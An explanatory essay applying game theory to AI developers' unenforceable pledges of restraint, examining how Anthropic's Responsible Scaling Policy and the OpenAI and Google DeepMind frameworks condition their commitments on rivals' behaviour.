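# When Unenforceable Promises of Restraint Hold Among Competing AI Developers

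## What a pledge of restraint is and why a rival might break it

A pledge of restraint is an AI developer's public promise to pause, slow or withhold the development or release of AI systems. No court, regulator or other outside body can enforce it. Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, have made such promises in company policies, in executives' essays and at an international summit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave the usual reasons: developers could lose control of AI systems, criminals could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and work on preventing these harms needs time to catch up.

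Competition makes the promises hard to keep. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The statement says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, a signatory who works at OpenAI, added that nobody was willing to stop alone. When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but that rivalry between the companies, the pursuit of profit and the US government's wish to stay ahead of China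 all discouraged it. Executives can therefore agree that everyone would be safer if AI development slowed, and still not slow down themselves.

### Three kinds of pledge

A *pause pledge* is a promise to stop training or release for a stated time or until some condition holds. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

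A *threshold pledge*, also called an if-then commitment, is a promise to add safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Sixteen companies made such a pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The UK government announced that each company would publish a framework setting out the risks it would consider intolerable. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, is a pledge of the same kind.

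A *conditional pledge* applies only if rivals show comparable restraint. For example, a company might promise to train no model above a certain size for as long as two named competitors also refrain. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) quotes a similar promise that OpenAI made in 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI about as broadly able as a person) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. That promise depended on the rival's values and lead rather than its restraint.

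The three forms carry different risks for a company. Under a pause pledge, it loses time whatever its rivals do. Under a threshold pledge, it gives up little until a model nears the threshold, so signing is easy and others learn little from its compliance in the early years. A conditional pledge protects a company from being the only one to slow down, but it works only if the company can find out what its rivals are doing.

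### Why racing can pay

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several models of this situation. Suppose two firms, A and B, must each decide whether to hold back or race. The table uses payoffs from two examples in *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), with the choices renamed. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

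| What the firms do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7, 7 | 9, 9 |
| A holds back, B races | 5, 8 | 0, 8 |
| A races, B holds back | 8, 5 | 8, 0 |
| Both race | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate. If developer B holds back, developer A gets 8 by racing and 7 by holding back. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 6 each, instead of the 7 each would get if both held back. Askell and colleagues described how this could happen in AI. A company that spends less on safety can move faster, which improves its position in the race and worsens its rivals' positions, giving them a reason to cut their own safety spending. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly what they would have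 been anyway, but their systems are more dangerous.

In an *assurance game*, or stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect if it does not. The older name, stag hunt, comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. In the table, if the other firm holds back, A gets 9 by holding back too and 8 by racing, so it gains nothing by cheating. The risk for A is that it holds back alone and gets 0. The outcome is stable when both firms hold back and also when both race.

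Askell and colleagues gave a general rule for how confident A must be that B will hold back. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's holding back. A should hold back if *p* times the payoff from mutual restraint, plus (1 − *p*) times the payoff from restraint alone, exceeds the same weighted average for racing. With the assurance numbers, the condition is 9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above 7/8. A needs to be almost 90 percent sure that B will hold back, even though both firms want the same outcome. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, the condition is 5 + 2*p* > 6 + 2*p*, which is false however much A trusts B.

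A *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. Each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, but gains most by letting the others pay. In an example with four companies, each can spend 10 on making AI safer, and every 10 spent is worth 4 to each company. If all four pay, each receives 16 and so gains 6. If only one pays, it loses 6. If three pay, the fourth receives 12 without spending anything. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, called this free-riding, and gave pollution and the use of natural resources as familiar cases. A lower chance of an AI disaster is also a public good, because it protects companies whether or not they slowed down.

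Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which concerns countries rather than companies, describes a similar split. Early formal work on the race to superintelligence modelled a race to the bottom. Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, later argued that states face a "trust dilemma", much like the assurance game. In their view, racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, so rational states do best if they all hold back.

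Much of this disagreement depends on how dangerous the racers think the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern in which neither firm can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means keeping roughly level with safety research. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, as in the assurance game, and a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival that never meant to follow.

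The low-risk case is less favourable to pledges than a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they have no shared reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, so the firms in their model ignore harm to everyone else; they note that firms which cared about that harm would find pacing easier to sustain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with the same feature, known as Deadlock. In a single round, two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones earn 1 each. But danger accumulates over the rounds. Two developers who stay safe throughout can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Mutual safety is therefore better for both once the chance of ruin passes about 13 percent, even though unsafe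 development still earns more in each individual round. If one company put that chance at 5 percent and another at 30 percent, they would disagree about whether mutual restraint was worth negotiating.

### What talk can change

Economists use *cheap talk* for messages that do not change anyone's payoffs, including the sender's. Farrell and Rabin add that such messages are nonbinding and that the listener cannot verify them. The textbook prediction is that cheap talk changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. If developer A announces that it will hold back, developer B still does better by racing, and so does A.

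Farrell and Rabin explain the prediction with two tests of a statement about one's own plans. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "We will hold back" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that plans to race would also like its rival to hold back, and it gains nothing by keeping its word.

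In the assurance game, the same pledge passes one test but fails the other. A firm that expects its rival to believe the pledge and hold back in response does best by holding back too. But a firm that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the rival should therefore give such a message no weight. Farrell and Rabin agreed that the argument had force, but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the two players cooperate.

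Experiments contradict the textbook prediction. People cooperate more in social dilemmas when they can talk beforehand, a finding Hoenow and Pourviseh describe as well known. They also found that announcing an intention without free discussion often fails to help. Farrell and Rabin noted that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a coordination game, cooperating if they expect the other player to. People in such studies mostly decide for themselves and for small sums, which differs considerably from a board deciding for shareholders.

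AI companies also deal with each other more than once. Askell and colleagues explained that repetition makes cooperation easier, because a player who defects today can expect retaliation tomorrow. But they warned that if AI progress becomes very rapid, development may come to resemble a game played once, with no later round in which to punish a defector.

### Unenforceable does not mean free to break

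A pledge of restraint is more than cheap talk if breaking it harms the company. No court or regulator can punish the breach itself, but customers can leave, employees can resign or protest, and a damaged reputation can lead to the regulation that the company hoped to avoid. Askell and colleagues listed such pressures among the ordinary incentives for firms to make safe products, but thought them weaker in AI than elsewhere because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is.

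Recruitment may be the strongest of these pressures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, Amodei wrote, the other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. Amodei is an executive whose own company benefits from this effect. The account also concerns rewards for good conduct, and does not show how many employees would leave a company that broke its word.

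Suppose a firm that promises to hold back and then races loses 2 points because staff and customers leave. In the prisoner's dilemma column, racing against a restrained rival then yields 6 instead of 8, less than the 7 from holding back. Racing against a rival that also races yields 4 instead of 6, less than the 5 from holding back. The firm now does better by keeping its promise in either case. But employees and customers may well forgive a firm whose rival broke its promise too. If they do, the penalty falls only on a firm that races alone, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each firm holds back if it expects the other to and races otherwise.

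### Sincere, kept and useful

Arguments about these promises often treat three questions as one: whether the company means what it promises, whether it will keep the promise, and whether keeping it will make anyone safer. The answers can differ. A company may promise restraint in good faith and then race because it no longer believes its rivals will hold back, which is the sensible choice in an assurance game. Another may promise for the publicity and keep its word because its researchers would otherwise leave. So both admirers and critics of an executive tend to infer too much from evidence about the executive's character.

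Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but still objected to letting the AI industry police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Proving Amodei's sincerity would not resolve that objection, which is about whether the public should rely on the promise.

A company can also keep its promise to the letter and reduce risk very little. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, danger depends on the more advanced of the two firms, so a pause by the one behind does nothing to lower it. Even a pause by the leader doesn't remove the danger at once, because systems that have already outrun safety research go on creating risk until the research catches up. How a company uses the time also matters. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because the models of that time were too weak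 to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He supported slowing down in 2026 because he thought current models could teach them this.

The first things to check in a pledge are its wording and the events that release the company from it. The next are what the company would gain by breaking it and how much experiments suggest a promise adds to those incentives. After that, it matters whether anyone can tell where the danger begins, and how firms, states, scientists and the AI companies themselves have treated comparable promises. The same checks are useful for writing a new pledge and for deciding how far to rely on the promises of 2026.

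## Read what has been promised and when it lapses

A pledge of restraint can sound firm and still allow a company to carry on as before. Its executives may decide that the danger has not arrived, its board may change the text, or a rival's behaviour may release it from the promise. Six questions help to find such gaps:

1. Whom does the pledge bind? A policy that the board has adopted commits a company more firmly than an essay by its chief executive.
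2. What action does it rule out? A company that promises not to release a model may still train it and use it internally.
3. What event triggers it? This could be a date, a test result or a judgement about what a model can do.
4. Who decides that the event has happened?
5. Who may amend the pledge, and how much notice must they give?
6. What conduct by rivals releases the company?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good text to practise on. It was the first policy of its kind, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also published nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026.

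### The promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

The first RSP listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause both development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

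That promise bound only Anthropic. It covered training as well as release, and Anthropic ran the tests that would trigger it. It also had an escape clause in a footnote, whose changes Williams and Freund traced. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government for regulation. The new wording meant that even a merely careless rival could free Anthropic from its promise, which the 2023 wording would not have allowed.

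The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records other changes made in 2024. Anthropic added a threshold for AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research. Instead of fixing its tests in advance, it began requiring staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would previously have triggered stronger safeguards, but now called only for further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of quality. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that it had finished its latest round three days late under the old rule.

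Anthropic revised its policy twice more in 2025. In March, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the same month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into force, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect this threat. The promise to pause remained through all these revisions, but its triggers and the safeguards it required had changed.

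### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (24 February 2026) removed it and separated what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to carry out its own plans whatever its rivals did, but wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

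What Anthropic recommends for the industry differs greatly from what it plans to do itself at the threshold for automated research and development, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. It recommends that a developer at this point make a strong argument that its models are safe from theft and misuse, even by people with the backing of a leading state and by malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, and report on the results. A company could do all of this and still be unable to make the recommended argument, which would have been a reason to stop under the old policy.

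The promises in the new text also vary in strength. Anthropic says it "will" maintain its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It "expects" to keep meeting the industry standard for protection against those weapons at the lower of two thresholds, but doesn't guarantee it. It calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, "not hard commitments".

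Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems, so the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, that its tests had proved too ambiguous to persuade others to act, and that some safeguards were beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

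Williams and Freund reported another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause, while not admitting it could mislead everyone else about the danger.

The collective-action argument is strongest for a company that isn't ahead, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model only a pause by the leader reduces the danger. The argument also assumes that rivals would carry on even if the company paused. Williams and Freund thought a pause by Anthropic might change what others did, because it would credibly signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously and could prompt governments to act. They added that a company that believes in the collective-action problem ought to push harder for regulation. Any developer can also make the same argument, and if each believes itself more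 careful than the rest, each will conclude that it should keep going.

### The promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept a narrower duty to delay in Appendix A of the new policy, which contains three conditional pledges. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and version 3.4 contain the same three. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

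| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
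| Competitors with strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

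"Highly capable" here covers only models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold for automated research and development. It can reach that conclusion if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Until Anthropic reaches that conclusion, the first two pledges require nothing, however dangerous a model may be in other respects.

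The first pledge lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic delays a model and learns three months later that a rival is close to building an equivalent, it is free to resume, even if it still cannot argue that its own model is safe. The pledge may also be hard to trigger. Appendix A does not define "soon" in months, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up would be unusual when the leading companies are so close together.

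The second pledge applies only when all close competitors are careful. If Anthropic and three rivals are near the threshold and all three rivals have excellent safeguards, Anthropic must match them before going further. If two have excellent safeguards and the third has almost none, the pledge doesn't apply. The first pledge doesn't apply either, because Anthropic has no clear lead. Appendix A therefore requires a delay when Anthropic is alone in front or when every close competitor is careful, but not when one reckless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is greatest.

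A rival that publishes little about its safeguards has much the same effect as a reckless one. Even if those safeguards are strong, Anthropic will lack the "strong evidence" that the second pledge requires. Anthropic acknowledged that it would often have too little information to know which situation it was in and would have to use its best judgement.

The old policy was conditional too, but the rewrite changed the starting point. As Williams and Freund explained, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. So when nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic can keep the lower safeguards, whereas the old policy required it to keep the higher ones until it had grounds to lower them.

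The third pledge is less demanding but easier to trigger, because it doesn't depend on a highly capable model. If a competitor introduced a much better filter for questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic could build one for a similar price, it would have to make a serious effort to do so, though it could keep releasing models in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcomed this pledge as support for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's improvements.

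Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This wording permits voluntary steps, such as the training delay Amodei announced in November 2026, but does not require them.

If none of the pledges applies, Anthropic is mostly left with a duty to explain itself. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges industry-wide AI risk to be high and cites its rivals' actions as part of its reason for continuing, the report must cover how its safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation. Williams and Freund doubted that such a report would alarm the public and governments as much as a pause would.

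### Who decides, and who can change the text

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development may go ahead. The officer also settles questions about what the policy means. When the case for continuing relies heavily on rivals' behaviour, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the Risk Report. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They may publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop a model.

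Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told US financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the second covers only that model.

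Their implications for Appendix A are less clear. The first pledge covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast about future models could meet half of its condition. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which models it meant or when it expected them. It wrote that it was still working out the implications, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A competitor would have had little information for judging whether Anthropic now had a duty to delay.

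METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble checking the trigger even with unusual access to unpublished company data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions also prevent those developers from confirming that they can rely on the pledge.

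Anthropic can also change the trigger. In February 2026 the threshold was a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic replaced this with the two tests described above. In July it narrowed the second test to exclude cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace stays the same. It explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that a steady overall pace might simply continue. That may well be a better definition of the danger, but because "highly capable" depends on the same threshold, each revision also changed when Anthropic would have to delay.

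The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect but need not give advance notice, so employees, customers and rivals who relied on the old text could learn of the change only that day.

### Did the rewrite break a promise?

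Holden Karnofsky, who had led the work on the new version of the policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to the mast like Odysseus, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

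Critics thought the problem went beyond a mistaken impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and wrote that they had presented it as an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it. Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause, and said people had chosen careers because of that promise.

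Karnofsky answered that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and was surprised at how few specifics critics had given about who had promised what to whom. In earlier writing on if-then commitments, Karnofsky had recommended escape clauses for when a less careful developer was about to build a more capable model. The first critic agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent but said that Anthropic's employees had never mentioned such a condition in their conversations. The critic's account is one person's recollection, but Williams and Freund also found that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

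The commenters also disagreed about what a commitment is. One defender of the policy argued that the old text had made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later change the text was a different question. The critic replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. On this view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came.

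Anthropic has the better case on the wording, because it had called the policy a living document and both earlier versions contained a release clause. But it did not use that clause to justify removing the promise. It amended the policy before any rival's conduct had forced it to, writing in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others pressed ahead, "has not yet arisen" and that it wanted to prepare for it. Anyone who had studied only the release clause would have thought the pledge more durable than it was.

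The critics are therefore right about what the promise was worth to people who relied on it. If a company can amend a pledge at will, its rivals and employees are relying on what its leaders will want later. Williams and Freund still preferred the rewrite to the alternatives. They thought Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway, and that keeping the promise while using the release clause would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Their first reaction was negative, and they came to view the rewrite more favourably mainly because of the new reports and the Roadmap. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

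### Release clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's equivalent of the RSP, allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

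OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because it applied only after a rival had acted, while Anthropic's could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. Other companies would also have learned from the public announcement that the rules had changed. But OpenAI made both judgements itself, and a promise to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival guarantees little if the rival has hardly any.

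Google DeepMind made a looser promise. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not say how many would have to do so, what evidence it would need or how far it could lower its own safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to show that Google DeepMind had broken this promise, because almost any shortfall elsewhere in the industry might excuse its own.

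In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence. Under this promise, the rival's conduct creates a duty instead of ending one. OpenAI suggested a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to separate agreements. It named no one else to judge a rival's values or chances, so it could keep competing indefinitely without breaking the promise if it never concluded that a competitor was both careful enough and close enough.

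## Work out whether breaking the promise would pay

Once it is clear what a pledge requires, the next step is to estimate what a developer would gain by breaking it. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0.

If the rival holds back, a developer gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

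If the lone racer's payoff falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because customers would leave a company that broke its word, racing is still better against a rival that races, but restraint is now better, by 3 to 2, against a rival that holds back. This is an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, so *p* must be at least one half. The earlier assurance example needed a probability of 7/8 because a developer lost 7 points there by holding back against a rival that raced, and loses only 1 here.

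### Where the payoffs come from

Nobody can measure these payoffs precisely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which uses a similar table, advises readers to put little weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to identify the game, but how much trust a developer needs also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The paper also disputes the usual order. It argues that racing leaves less time for caution, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, which would make the lone racer's 5 too high.

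Executives' statements are weak evidence about the order of the payoffs. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, took the exchange to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals did the same, as in an assurance game. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, with a payoff of 3 rather than 1, and could truthfully give the same answers. A more revealing question would be whether a company would stop if its rivals had already stopped and could not find out for six months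 if it kept racing.

The payoffs may also differ between the two developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the choice between racing and pausing with four variables: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence and uncertainty about the technology. A frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that people chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk explained less of their behaviour. Under the same pledge, a company in second place may therefore face a prisoner's dilemma while the leader faces an assurance game, so it helps to fill in the table separately for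 each.

Even a leader may race to avoid a small loss. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh compared a leader that raced throughout with one that slowed down until its rival caught up and then raced again. The rival raced throughout in both cases. Slowing down reduced the leader's payoff by about 1.5 percent, from 0.3448 to 0.3396, so a firm that maximises profit would race.

### Would a developer that planned to race make the same promise?

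In the assurance game, a developer's promise to hold back could give its rival the confidence it needs, if the rival believes the promise. But the promise fails one of Farrell and Rabin's two tests, because a developer that has decided to race would make it too. That developer gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races.

This objection, which Aumann raised in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), applies only if a developer that races gains from its rival's restraint. If the lone racer's payoff were 1 instead of 2, a developer that planned to race would get 1 whatever its rival did, so it would have no reason to mislead the rival. In AI, a company that races usually gains when a rival slows down, because it can take the rival's customers. Aumann's objection therefore applies to most pledges of restraint.

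*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Joseph Farrell's 1988 reply that much depends on when the speaker decides what to do. He found the objection compelling if the speaker chooses an action before a message. If the message comes first, the speaker may still be undecided, and expecting the listener to believe the promise then gives the speaker a reason to keep it.

Two sets of experiments tested the objection and reached different results. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had students in Manchester play assurance games for money, with a new partner in each of ten rounds. Both players announced their intentions by computer at the same time and then chose. In one version, the safe option earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so Aumann's objection did not apply. In the other, it earned 900 if the partner tried to cooperate and 700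 otherwise, which gave players a reason to mislead each other.

Charness had students in Barcelona play similar games in which only one player sent a written message. In most sessions, this player wrote the message before choosing. In some, the player had to choose first, and both players knew it. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma for comparison.

| Experiment | Who promised to cooperate | How often both then cooperated |
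|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, no reason to mislead | Both players | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| Clark and colleagues, reason to mislead | Both players | 32 of 130 (25%) |
| Charness, promise before choice | One player | 282 of 315 (90%) |
| Charness, choice before promise | One player | 68 of 147 (46%) |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player | 1 of 71 (1%) |

The Manchester results support Aumann. Clark and colleagues calculated that, given how other players behaved, announcing cooperation and then not cooperating was the most profitable choice in the second version. The first Barcelona result contradicts Aumann, because the promises clearly carried information. Without messages, both players cooperated only 16 percent of the time.

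Charness then repeated the second Manchester game with one-way written messages, and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 cases. The payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. Charness suggested that simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret, that writing may be more credible than a computer message, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other, but could not determine which explanation was right. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who promised to cooperate did so only about one time in ten. Guilt aversion, the reluctance to let down someone who expects you to act well, evidently did little to make them keep their promises.

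The results gave more support to Farrell's distinction. When players had to choose before promising, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time, two almost never did, and two stayed mixed. On the most cautious statistical test, these results did not differ from those without messages. A company that promises to slow down after fixing its training schedule is much like a player who chose first. An observer should therefore find out whether the company changed any plans after making the promise.

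### How long a breach can stay hidden

Developers deal with each other repeatedly, so even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in racing. Suppose both developers hold back until one discovers that the other has cheated, after which both race for good. Game theorists call this rule a *grim trigger*. Let *T* be a developer's monthly payoff from racing alone, *R* from mutual restraint and *P* from mutual racing. Let *d* be the weight a developer puts on the next month, so that with *d* = 0.9 a payoff next month counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now. Let *k* be the number of months it takes to detect cheating.

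A developer that keeps its promise gets *R* every month, which is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. One that cheats gets *T* for *k* months and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ]/(1 − *d*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ. Rearranging gives

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

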